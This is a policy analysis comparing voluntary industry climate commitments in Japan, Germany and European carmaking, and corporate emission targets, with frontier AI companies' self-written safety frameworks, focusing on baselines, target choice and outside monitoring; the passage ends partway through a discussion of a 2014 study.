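# What industry voluntary climate plans predict about voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

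## What are industry climate plans and AI safety frameworks, and why compare them?

In the 1990s, as governments discussed energy taxes and new rules, industry federations in Japan, Germany and several other countries began writing their own plans to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which they offered as a voluntary alternative. More than twenty-five years later, the companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing policies on how they will test those models for severe risks and what they will do if they find any. Both raise the question of whether an industry that writes its own limits does more than it would have done anyway.

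The first voluntary AI safety framework dates from September 2023, so anyone who wants to know how such promises tend to turn out has to look at older ones. Economists have had decades to study the results of industry climate plans.

### Three kinds of voluntary approach

Researchers usually sort voluntary environmental promises by how involved the government is. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) distinguishes three kinds.

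In a unilateral commitment, firms set their own targets and the rules for checking whether they meet them. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984, when it feared new laws after a series of major accidents. Outside assessors have checked Canadian plants since 1993. The French chemical industry adopted its version in 1990, when there had been no recent accident and no new law was expected, and relied on firms' own reports. Börkey and Lévêque found that the typical unilateral commitment was weaker still, with qualitative targets and no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

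In a public voluntary programme, a public body writes the standard and firms choose whether to adopt it. The European Union has run one such programme, the Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, since 1993. To register, a firm must adopt an environmental policy, review its sites, set up an improvement programme and have all of this verified. In return, it may advertise its participation.

In a negotiated agreement, an industry makes commitments to the government, usually in return for a tax discount or for the government holding back a law. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, gives packaging as an example. In several European countries, producers, wholesalers and retailers jointly promised to reach an overall recycling target by a fixed year.

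According to Barth and colleagues, a profit-seeking firm may make voluntary commitments because it expects lower input costs (for example, from saving energy), a better reputation, more sales to green-minded customers, or a way to avoid regulation. A firm trying to avoid regulation may hope for a softer target than a law would have imposed, in which case the public loses. Or it may accept the same target, or even a tougher one, in exchange for freedom over how to reach it, in which case both sides can gain. It can be hard for outsiders to tell these two cases apart.

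### The three federation cases

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, launched its Voluntary Action Plan on the Environment in 1997, months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. Keidanren's outline of the plan lists 36 industries and 137 organisations as participants and describes the effort as "free from compulsion by any government or regulatory body". The main goal, which Keidanren (2003) restated, was to bring carbon dioxide emissions from the industrial and energy-converting sectors in fiscal 2010 below their 1990 level. Each industry chose its own target, and *Japanese Industries’ Voluntary approaches* (Komiyama, 2015), a presentation from Japan's economy ministry, says they did so before the government had set any. The plan was large. The 35 industries it then covered in those sectors emitted 505 million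 tonnes of carbon dioxide in fiscal 2005, according to Japan for Sustainability's *Japan's Major Industries Reduce 2005 CO2 Emissions by 0.6% over 1990* (2007). It was also non-binding, and Kiko Network's *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* points out that Keidanren never made a commitment to the government to meet the target.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) had moved first. In March 1995 it and a group of trade associations pledged to cut specific carbon dioxide emissions by "up to" 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. "Specific" means per unit of output, so this was an intensity target, and total emissions could still rise if output grew fast enough. The words "up to" drew a lot of criticism. Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, call the first version merely symbolic, since any cut would have satisfied it. A year later the associations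 changed the pledge to a flat 20% cut from 1990 levels.

The European Environment Agency's case study *Germany* describes the result as a gentlemen's agreement, with no sanctions and no targets for individual companies. It says the industry associations wanted the declaration in order to avoid a carbon and energy tax and an ordinance on the use of waste heat, both of which the government was threatening. The German case is hard to classify because industry chose the targets, which suggests a unilateral commitment, but ministries were involved from the start and pressed for the revisions. The IEA's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts* records that the bargain was explicit by the second update, in November 2000, when the government postponed regulatory measures in return for tougher targets.

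The *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (1995), which the Japanese and German federations produced from a meeting in Cologne that November, rejected an energy tax and favoured voluntary agreements.

The European carmakers' commitment of 1998 covered emissions from their products rather than their factories. The European Automobile Manufacturers Association, ACEA, promised that the new cars its members sold in the European Union would emit on average no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise in 1999, with a deadline of 2009, according to a later European Union regulation (2009). In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission agreed to monitor progress jointly with ACEA and stated that it intended to propose a law if the carmakers missed the 2008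 target through their own fault or fell too far behind before then.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is an AI company's written policy for handling catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add stronger security, controls on who can use the model and how, and real-time monitoring.

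To write such a commitment, a company starts with a threat model, which is a plausible route from the AI system to a catastrophe. Common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up everything else. The company then sets a capability threshold by naming the ability that would make that route possible. It tests its models for this ability, usually before release and sometimes also during training, and tries to draw out everything they can do, because a less thorough test could miss a dangerous ability.

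Under these frameworks, a company adds safeguards when a model comes close to the threshold. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model. Many companies say they will hold back the release, or even stop development, if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

Not every framework has all of these parts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had safeguards for deployed models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

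Companies have already acted on some of these commitments. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework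 would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do on reaching one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach later if they publicly gave reasons.

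Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve with a published framework, and Bengio and colleagues note that the number had more than doubled that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR did not count.

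The documents change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

### Business-as-usual, and how to meet a target without doing anything

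Suppose a sector's energy use per tonne of product has been falling by 1.5% a year for decades, because fuel costs money and new machines are more efficient than old ones. The sector now promises a 20% cut over fifteen years. If the old trend continues, energy use per tonne will fall by that much anyway. The sector would then meet its target in full, with every monitoring report accurate, even though the promise had no effect.

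To find the effect of a promise, then, one has to compare the outcome with business-as-usual. Böhringer and Frondel define this as what would have happened without the promise if all other conditions, particularly prices, had changed as they actually did. Comparing the outcome with the starting year instead means crediting the promise with every improvement since then, whatever the cause. Böhringer and Frondel say that the monitoring of the German declaration implicitly relied on this comparison with the starting year.

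Germany is a rather extreme example. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, calculated that industry had already met most of its 2005 commitments in 1994 and 1995, before it signed the 1996 version of the declaration. This was partly because of German reunification, as emissions fell when old plants in the east closed or got new equipment. The declaration may still have had some effect, since talks about it began in 1990 and some firms could have acted early. But the fact that an industry met its target is, by itself, weak evidence that its commitment had an effect.

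The opposite error is also possible. The committee that evaluated the Keidanren plan in 2003 observed that an industry with an absolute target can miss it despite considerable effort if economic conditions are unfavorable, and can meet it with hardly any effort if they are favorable.

Nobody can observe business-as-usual, so somebody has to estimate it, and the industry generally knows more than anyone else about what it was going to do. Keidanren forecast that if its members stopped following their plans, emissions in 2010 would be 8.4% above the 1990 level. Its own evaluation committee complained that no one could verify the figure, because the forecasts rested on unstated assumptions about future production.

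Böhringer and Frondel hypothesize that if outsiders can't tell a real effort from business-as-usual, a sensible industry will promise business-as-usual, call it an effort, and benefit from the delay in regulation. They allow that a promise could still matter, because firms often overlook cost-saving measures that would pay for themselves, and a public pledge might push them to look harder.

### Why put the two side by side

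Safety frameworks resemble the climate plans in three ways that matter here. The first is that companies set their own targets. An AI company picks its own thresholds and safeguards, so in Börkey and Lévêque's classification a framework is mostly a unilateral commitment, with a small element of the public voluntary programme because governments helped to spread the Seoul template.

We also can't observe what a company would have done without its plan or framework. An AI company already has reasons to protect its weights from theft and keep its products out of scandals, and it would presumably do some testing without a framework, though no one knows how much. Before asking what a framework changed, we need to know whether the company followed it, and with AI even that can be hard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies and found their commitments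 vague enough that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them. Most of the climate plans at least had a number to check.

Finally, companies made both sets of promises while facing possible legislation. German industry faced the tax and the heat ordinance, and the Commission had said it intended to legislate on cars. AI companies wrote their frameworks while legislators in Brussels and several American states were drafting bills, some of which have since become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does.

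The clearest difference is who makes the promise, since a federation sets a target for hundreds or thousands of firms, while an AI company sets one for itself. Böhringer and Frondel think this matters a good deal because when a whole industry misses its target, no single firm feels much embarrassment. An industry-wide pledge also invites free-riding, because a firm that does nothing still avoids the tax that other firms' efforts prevented. They therefore wanted targets for individual firms, as in AI frameworks, but they also wanted regulators to negotiate those targets. There is less climate research on promises by single companies. Börkey and Lévêque noted that many large European firms had their own environmental plans by 1998, but did not treat these as a separate type, since most already ran under EMAS or the international ISO 14000 standards.

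## How did federations set their targets, and who checked them?

In both countries, each industry association set its own target. Neither federation worked out how much industry as a whole could cut and then divided that total among the associations. The BDI combined the German targets into a single declaration, while Keidanren announced an overall goal that the Japanese targets did not add up to.

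### Building a target in Japan

An association joining the Keidanren plan first chose whether to limit its total carbon dioxide emissions, its total energy use, or either of these per unit of output. In a progress report covering 35 industries, Keidanren (2005) counted 13 with a target for total emissions, 5 for total energy use and 22 for emissions or energy use per unit of output. Several industries had more than one target.

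Most associations used 1990 as their base year, but the bearing and machine-tool makers used 1997 and the dairy industry used 2000. Dairies used about 3% more energy per unit of output in 2000 than in 1990, so the later base year gave them a slightly easier starting point.

An intensity also needs a measure of output, and this left more room for choice than one might expect. In 2003 the electronics industry measured output by its sales value. Keidanren's Evaluation Committee pointed out that a fall in prices would then make the industry look less efficient even if nothing had changed in its factories. In the 2005 report, the industry's output index suddenly doubled, from 1.11 to 2.24 in a single year (with 1990 as 1). Its emissions per unit of output went from 36% above the 1990 level to 31% below it, while its actual emissions rose by 2%. Keidanren's table gives no reason for the jump. A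 switch to price-adjusted output would explain it, and the environmental group Kiko Network reported in 2007 that the electronics industry was using price-adjusted output while carmakers, whose prices were rising, used unadjusted sales. The switch may well have corrected a real distortion, but it also turned a bad result into a good one. (The carmakers had a target for total emissions, so their choice only flattered their reported efficiency.)

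Finally, the association had to choose a target figure. The committee interviewed six industries in its first year, and each used a different method. One took a weighted average of the targets its member companies had set for themselves. Another asked members how much they thought they could cut and used the median answer, so about half of them already expected to cut at least that much. A third added up the savings from individual measures. These methods all relied on the companies' own view of what was feasible, and the committee postponed judging whether the targets were suitable until later years.

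Keidanren's overall goal was to get emissions below the 1990 level, but according to Kiko Network's *False or True?* (2007), the government's plan for meeting Japan's Kyoto target assumed an 8.6% cut from industry. The gap is large, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same sectors because Keidanren's goal also included power stations and refineries. In 2005, Keidanren forecast that its 35 industries would end up 2.6% below 1990. By then the cabinet had given the Keidanren plan the central role in cutting industrial emissions.

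### What an intensity target leaves out

Total emissions are output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. If output grows by 30% and emissions per unit fall by 10%, total emissions rise by 17% (1.30 × 0.90 = 1.17), but the industry can still report a 10% improvement. To keep total emissions flat, it would have had to cut emissions per unit by 23%.

Keidanren's figures for 1990 to 2004 include several cases like this, and some that went the other way.

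| Industry | Indicator chosen | Output | CO2 per unit of output | Total CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | Energy intensity | +50% | −12% | +32% |
| Electric power | CO2 intensity | +31% | 0% | +31% |
| Soft drinks | CO2 and energy intensity | +95% | +8% | +109% |
| Cement | Energy intensity | −23% | 0% | −23% |
| Iron and steel | Total energy use | +1% | −7% | −5% |
| Carmakers | Total CO2 | +5% | −26% | −23% |
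| Pharmaceuticals | Total CO2 | +73% | −21% | +37% |

Kiko Network accused the associations of choosing whichever indicator suited them, with growing industries taking intensity targets and shrinking industries taking targets for their totals. Keidanren's data mostly support this for the biggest emitters. In 1997, when the plan began, output in electric power, oil refining, chemicals and electronics was 19% to 44% above its 1990 level, and all four chose intensity targets. Steel output was 8% below its 1990 level and car output 6% below, and both industries chose targets for their totals.

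Not every association ended up with the most convenient indicator. The drug companies accepted a limit on total emissions although their output had already grown by a third. An association also had to forecast its own production correctly to pick a convenient indicator. The cement makers chose an intensity target because, as Kiko Network notes, they expected to grow, but their output then fell by almost a quarter, and a target for total emissions would have made them look far better.

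Letting associations choose their own indicators also made the plan hard to follow. The Evaluation Committee wrote in 2003 that outsiders could not tell why indicators differed between industries, and asked each association to at least explain its choice. In 2005 it complained that some still had not.

### Did review make the targets tougher?

In the autumn of 2007, 18 Japanese industries raised their targets. Kiko Network compared the new targets with current performance and found that 11 of the 18 had already done better than their new targets required. It described these increases as targets "in name only".

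The government's account is more favourable. According to Komiyama, 114 industries set targets, including many outside Keidanren's core group, and 38 of them tightened their targets after encouragement during the annual reviews. Tezuka (2015), in *Keidanren's Committment For Low Carbon Society*, reported that 29 of Keidanren's own 61 participating organisations had raised their targets, and argued that this proved countries could use the same "pledge and review" approach under the Paris Agreement.

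These claims are compatible, because Komiyama and Tezuka counted the targets that were raised, while Kiko Network asked whether the new targets went beyond what the industry had already achieved. A target weaker than current performance requires no further improvement, although it makes slipping back a little harder. Neither Komiyama nor Tezuka separates increases that went beyond current performance from those that didn't, so the official counts are weak evidence of extra effort. Still, seven of the 18 industries set targets they had not yet met, which is more than one would expect if the reviews had been only for show.

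Kiko Network also criticized what it called the "convoy system". Associations published only industry totals, so outsiders could not see which companies had contributed. Firms that invested heavily got no credit, and free-riders went unnoticed. About 5,000 large sites already reported their fuel use, production and energy efficiency to the economy ministry each year under the energy conservation law, and Kiko Network wanted the ministry to publish those reports.

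### Japan's reviewers

Companies sent their data to their association, which passed on a total to Keidanren's secretariat. The secretariat combined the totals and published the results every year. From the fifth annual survey onwards, it gave associations a standard electronic form with built-in formulas and recalculated all electricity emissions in the same way. But the accuracy of its results still depended on the totals it received. Of the six industries that the Evaluation Committee examined, three surveyed every company, while one surveyed companies covering only about 30% of the industry and estimated the rest.

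Keidanren set up the Evaluation Committee in July 2002, after the government called for more transparency and credibility. Mitsutsune Yamaguchi, an economist at Teikyo University, chaired it. The other five members included an engineering professor, the head of a green purchasing network and an adviser to Kobe Steel. The committee could inspect the associations' submissions, interview the associations, and publish recommendations. Its statutes gave it no power to reject a target or penalise anyone for missing one.

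Keidanren acted on some of the committee's criticisms. The committee had complained that the forecasts for 2010 rested on unstated assumptions, and by 2005 Keidanren was basing most of them on common government projections. The committee also wanted a way to check whether the overall goal was within reach, and Keidanren responded with an estimate built from the forecasts of the seven largest industries. Keidanren's 2005 report lists fourteen points from the committee's latest review, each with a reply. Nine of them, including the request to explain the choice of indicator, received the same one-sentence reply that the matter was "planned to be addressed" in the reports on individual industries.

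The economy ministry ran a separate review. Seven working groups of academics and other researchers, each responsible for a few related sectors, examined the plans of 41 industries every year. They reported to a joint conference of government advisory councils, and a body led by the prime minister reviewed climate policy as a whole. These groups could question an association directly and press it to aim higher. Komiyama credits this encouragement for the 38 tighter targets. By 2015, the ministry was also sending out the main discussion points before meetings and publishing each industry's performance data as spreadsheets. It opened a public website for this material in September 2014, after a new plan had replaced the original one. Komiyama concedes that even with these reviews, implementation was "not always guaranteed".

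In Japan, many people checked the arithmetic, and a few could ask an industry difficult questions. An industry that answered badly risked only embarrassment. Tezuka's own diagram of the process lists peer, public and expert pressure, but no legal sanction.

### From "up to 20%" to 28% in Germany

The German government and the electricity, industrial energy and chemical associations first discussed a declaration in 1990. According to the European Environment Agency, talks slowed in 1992 and picked up again only in December 1994, when Germany was about to host a UN climate conference in Berlin and wanted something to present. The threatened tax and heat ordinance also helped revive them. A review of Germany's climate policy under the UN climate convention records that industry offered to act voluntarily on condition that the government did not introduce the tax.

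The first declaration measured its target of "up to 20%" from 1987, which let industry claim eight years of past improvements. The associations had set the figures with little outside influence, and there was no monitoring. Research institutes and environmental groups criticized the declaration, and Böhringer and Frondel report that the government also criticized it severely.

A year later, when industry switched to a flat 20% cut from 1990 levels, four more associations joined, twelve associations adopted absolute targets alongside their intensity targets, and the BDI accepted outside monitoring. Industry still promised only to "voluntarily make special efforts" to reach the 20%, in the wording of a German paper for the G8 Environmental Futures Forum (2000).

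The new base year tightened the targets by excluding three years of past progress, though cement, glass and lime kept 1987 as their base year. Buttermann and Hillebrand note in *CO2-Monitoring in German Industry* that most associations extended their targets to the whole of Germany at the same time. This made the change less strict, because they could count the gains from reunification. The potash industry, for example, promised to cut emissions per tonne of raw salt by 66%, but it had achieved 98% of that cut by 1995.

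German associations could also choose their own indicators. Steelmakers measured emissions per tonne of rolled steel. The chemical industry made too many different products to use a per-tonne measure, so it divided an index of energy use by an index of production. The oil industry promised a 25% cut in heating oil burned per square metre of housing, a target that covered its customers' boilers rather than its own refineries. The BDI had no authority to require tougher targets from the associations, and the associations had no authority over their members. People involved told the European Environment Agency that associations had often deliberately set targets that were easy to reach.

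By 2000, halfway through the period, most of the 18 associations then taking part had met their targets. The government again pushed for more, and that November industry agreed to a 28% cut by 2005 and a 35% cut across six greenhouse gases by 2012, both from 1990 levels. According to the IEA, a supplement added a cut of 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010. Not every industry tightened its own target, however. In 2002 Böhringer and Frondel found that cement makers were still working to the one they had set in 1996.

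Outside pressure preceded both revisions. In 1996 it came from both critics and the government, and in 2000 it came from the government, which could see that the old target would bring no further improvement. There is little evidence that the associations would have tightened their targets on their own.

### Germany's outside monitor

The monitor was RWI, an economics institute in Essen. It had a stronger position than Keidanren's committee in one respect, because monitoring was part of the 1996 deal and RWI published its own assessment of each industry. It used statistical methods to remove the effects of weather and the business cycle, so that a drop in energy use caused by a mild winter would not be counted as energy saving.

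But RWI did not inspect companies. The emissions figures came from energy data that firms with more than 20 employees already had to send to the statistical offices. The European Environment Agency doubted that every company knew its own emissions. RWI relied on reports from the associations to learn what firms had done. Buttermann and Hillebrand, who carried out the monitoring, describe these reports as uneven and explain that good ones would require staff time and access to internal company information. They also admit that the measures in the reports "cannot be attributed to the voluntary obligation alone".

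RWI pointed out that the targets were weak. It calculated that industries had on average covered up to 75% of the distance to their targets before the declaration took effect, and advised those that were nearly there to reconsider their targets. It could not make them do so. That was up to the government, which had warned in 1995 that it would turn to regulation and taxes if the pledge amounted to little more than business as usual.

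To carry out that threat, the government would have needed to know what business-as-usual was. RWI's reports could not provide that baseline, and according to Böhringer and Frondel, the older data needed for a proper comparison were not available for most industries.

### What happens when a company writes its own target

A climate target that a single company sets for itself is a closer parallel to an AI safety framework, and there is now good evidence on how such targets end.

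*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The data came from CDP, an organisation that asks companies every year about their targets and progress. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought. The companies had promised an average cut of about 24%.

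633 companies (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before it ended, without having met it. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared". They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so these 320 were still filling in the survey.

Some of the 320 companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, which is reasonable. But the group had also been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. For companies with absolute targets, the researchers could calculate the result from reported emissions, and 63% would have missed. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020.

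Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

The missed targets drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the 88 companies (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan), all of which had admitted the failure. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. They also found no significant change in share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings when companies missed their targets. Announcing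 a target, however, had improved companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings.

This gives companies an incentive to announce a target and then say nothing more about it. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz did fall by 4% to 6% around the time of the news reports, though two companies are very little evidence. Jiang and colleagues worry that the few penalties there are may fall on the firms that admit missing their targets.

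Disclosure rules may not fix this problem. In the study, 34% of the companies' targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it publicly. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere report their successes less reliably. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and countries with disclosure rules differ from the rest in many other ways.

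The 61% success rate also warrants some caution, because companies reported the results themselves and some may have promised no more than business as usual. The companies that set 2020 targets had better environmental records than others in the CDP data, so the sample was probably favourable.

The federations did better on this point. An association could set an easy target, but it would have struggled to drop that target unnoticed, because Keidanren's secretariat and RWI published progress against every industry's target each year, and the Evaluation Committee asked for a written reason whenever an industry changed one.

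Company targets have become more common since 2020. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of those targets at risk. Japan Today's *Hushing and hedging*, an AFP report from September 2026, describes American companies weakening their targets or letting them lapse during President Trump's second term. Coca-Cola and Pepsi changed their base years and lowered their ambitions. Walmart acknowledged in a 2024 report that it would miss its 2025 emissions target.

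Google and Meta, two of the companies in the AFP report, have also written AI safety frameworks. Google pledged in 2020 to run on carbon-free energy by 2030, but acknowledged this year that its emissions were still rising. Meta left RE100, a group of companies that promise to buy only renewable electricity. AFP links the wider retreat partly to the rush to build data centres for AI, which has led technology companies to seek gas-fired power.

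## Did German industry's declaration cut emissions below business-as-usual?

Judged by its targets, the German declaration succeeded. RWI's *Statusbericht 2011 und 2012 zur Umsetzung der Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2013) counted 18 of 22 industry targets as met by 2012 and put the average attainment at 117%. That average is a bit generous because one industry's surplus can offset another's shortfall. Refineries scored 260% on an easy target, while ceramic tile makers scored 56%. Capping each score at 100% would lower the average to 95%.

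The bigger problem is that RWI measured everything against a 1990 baseline, so its figures don't show what would have happened without the declaration. There is little evidence on that question. Most of it suggests the declaration had little additional effect in its early years, and the one study that found a large effect has serious flaws.

### Three ways to estimate a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting year, as in RWI's reports. Evaluators often use it because it requires no older data, but it can be badly wrong. German hard coal mining promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 75% and easily beat that target, largely because its output fell by 85%. Recessions have a similar effect. Emissions from the participating industries were 20% below their 1990 level in 2008 and 26% below it in 2009. RWI's *Statusbericht 2009 zur Umsetzung der Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesrepublik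 Deutschland* (2010) attributes the drop partly to the economic crisis, and emissions rebounded somewhat the following year.

Another method extends the past trend, assuming that whatever drove earlier improvements would have continued at the same pace. The European Environment Agency called this assumption statistically untenable, because industries change and a recent burst of investment may leave less to gain later. Buttermann and Hillebrand add that kilns and similar equipment can last more than 30 years, so efficiency tends to improve in jumps. Overestimating how much industry would have improved anyway hides real effort, while underestimating it gives the plan credit it doesn't deserve.

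The third option is to compare participants with firms or industries that stayed out. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among participants. If participants cut their emissions by 20% and outsiders by 12%, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. This removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a mild winter. It assumes the two groups would have changed in parallel without the plan, which is doubtful if the participants are steelworks and the outsiders are mostly offices. Free-riding can also bias the result. If the plan prevents a tax that everyone would have paid, outsiders save less energy than they otherwise would, which makes the estimated effect too large. The method also needs data on both groups from before the plan.

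### The cement test

Of the 18 associations in the declaration, only the cement makers had usable data from before it. Böhringer and Frondel therefore couldn't use difference-in-differences, so they extended the cement industry's pre-declaration trend instead.

They took the fuel needed to make a kilogram of cement in each year from 1974 to 1995 and fitted a line to it. Fuel use fell by 0.63% a year on average. In its linear form, the result was:

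fuel use (kJ per kg) = 43,636.11 − 20.37606 × year

For 2005, this gives 43,636.11 − 40,854.00, or about 2,782 kJ per kg. The cement industry had promised to reach 2,800, almost exactly the level it would have reached if the old trend had continued.

The promise was a 20% cut from 1987, but a fall of 0.63% a year adds up to only about 11% over 18 years. German reunification seems to explain the difference. According to the European Environment Agency's figures, cement plants used 3,130 kJ per kg in western Germany in 1987 and 4,250 in the east, for an average of 3,510. The industry measured its 20% from that average, whereas Böhringer and Frondel's trend line gives about 3,149 for 1987, close to the western figure. By 1995 energy use had fallen to 3,180 in the east and 3,000 nationally, which was 72% of the promised cut. The remaining 200 kJ per kg had to come over ten years, or 20 a year,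 which is close to the trend of 20.4.

The first results after the declaration were no better than the trend. Buttermann and Hillebrand report fuel use of 2,995 kJ per kg in 1996 and 2,976 in 1997, each about 1% above the trend. They also estimate that modernising existing kilns avoided a little over 39,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The industry emitted about 10 million tonnes, so this saved roughly 0.4%, less than one year of improvement at the trend rate.

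### How much the cement test proves

Böhringer and Frondel took business-as-usual as their starting hypothesis and could not reject it. This doesn't prove that the declaration had no effect. Their standard errors imply a 99% forecast interval for 2005 of about 2,450 to 3,115 kJ per kg, so the test would not have detected an extra cut in fuel use of 10% below the trend, which is half the size of the whole promised cut.

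Their main comparison is also between the trend and the target. They wrote in 2002 with data up to 1999, so they could not know what cement makers would achieve by 2005. Their result is good evidence that the target was unambitious, but weaker evidence about what the industry did.

The model leaves out energy prices as well. Böhringer and Frondel argue that this is cautious, because a future price rise would push fuel use below their forecast even without a declaration. But the omission could also lead the model to understate the industry's effort. The trend covers a decade of expensive oil after 1973, and energy later became cheaper. Buttermann and Hillebrand calculate that energy costs per unit of production in German manufacturing fell by 14% between 1993 and 1997, though only by 3% in the group of industries that includes cement. With less to gain from saving fuel, the industry might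 have made slower progress without the declaration, in which case even staying on trend would have taken some effort.

The choice of starting year matters even more. Böhringer and Frondel dropped the years before 1974 because fuel use fell by about a fifth in one year after the first oil shock. Including the data from 1960 onwards doubles the average improvement to 1.3% a year. At that pace, fuel use would fall from its 1995 level to about 2,630 kJ per kg in 2005, so the target of 2,800 would be weaker than business-as-usual.

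A later starting year suggests that the target did require cuts beyond business-as-usual. In western plants, fuel use fell only from 2,990 to 2,950 kJ per kg between 1990 and 1995, or 0.27% a year. At that pace, the whole industry would have reached about 2,920 in 2005, and meeting the target would have required a further 4% cut. This trend rests on only two data points, and the eastern plants still had some catching up to do. Even so, three defensible starting years each lead to a different conclusion about the same target.

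Cement was also a small part of the declaration, with about 1.5% of the emissions it covered in 1990.

The industry later far exceeded its target, but on a different measure. Hoenig and Schneider's *German Cement Industry's Voluntary Efforts on the Issue of Climate Change* (2001) reports that the industry changed its fuel target in 2000 to a 28% cut in energy-related carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, from 1990 to 2008–2012. Böhringer and Frondel still treated the fuel target as valid in 2002. RWI put attainment in 2012 at 176%, a cut of about 49%. Much of this came from burning old tyres, waste oil, scrap wood and industrial waste, which by then supplied 61% of the kilns' heat. The industry's calculation leaves out the emissions from these fuels, so a plant could use as much energy as before and still report a large cut. Burning waste also saves on coal, so plants might well have switched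 even without a declaration.

### What can be said about the other industries

The European Environment Agency's case study includes some older figures for other industries, mostly the total improvement between two years. They are too crude for a regression, but they allow a rough comparison with the 1996 targets.

| Industry | Past fall in energy use per unit | Target for 1990–2005 | Yearly fall needed |
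|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 2.3% a year (1970–1990) | 30% | 2.3% |
| Steel | 1.9% a year (1975–1992) | 16–17% (CO2 per tonne) | 1.2% |
| Non-ferrous metals | 3.2% a year (1975–1992) | 22% | 1.6% |
| Paper | 2.8% a year (1975–1992) | 20% | 1.5% |

The chemical industry promised to keep improving at its old pace, and the other three promised to improve more slowly than before. Slower improvement could still take effort, because the cheapest savings tend to come first, and Buttermann and Hillebrand thought some production processes were approaching their technical limits. But the new targets also counted the gains from reunification.

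Other early assessments were similar. According to the European Environment Agency, the German economic research institute DIW expected industry to reach its 1995 target without additional measures. The DIW report *German Industry's Voluntary Commitment to reduce CO2 Emissions* (Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing, 1995) called the commitment "no substitute for an active policy". Industry reached the targets early, which Kübler thought was what economic theory predicts, since companies in a competitive market can't do more for the environment than the market allows.

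The European Environment Agency also looked for extra activity and found mainly publications and workshops. As of 1997, participants seemed to have spent only slightly more than they would have spent on energy efficiency anyway to save money. This is fairly direct evidence against a large effect, although it comes from the first year or two.

The declaration plausibly had some small effects. The electricity association wrote guidelines for its 900 members on helping customers use less power. Large utilities already knew most of their options for saving energy, but many smaller ones did not. Some of the association's other measures would have gone ahead anyway, but the declaration widened their scope. Böhringer and Frondel thought a public pledge might bring out overlooked savings of this kind.

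### The study that found a large effect

In *Voluntary Agreements and CO2 Reduction*, Parlow and Hövelmann (2014) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They compared 14 mostly energy-intensive German industries that took part in the declaration with 43 that did not, using data for 1995 to 2010. In their two main models, participation was associated with carbon dioxide emissions about 25% and 29% lower. They attribute this difference to the government's threat of a tax.

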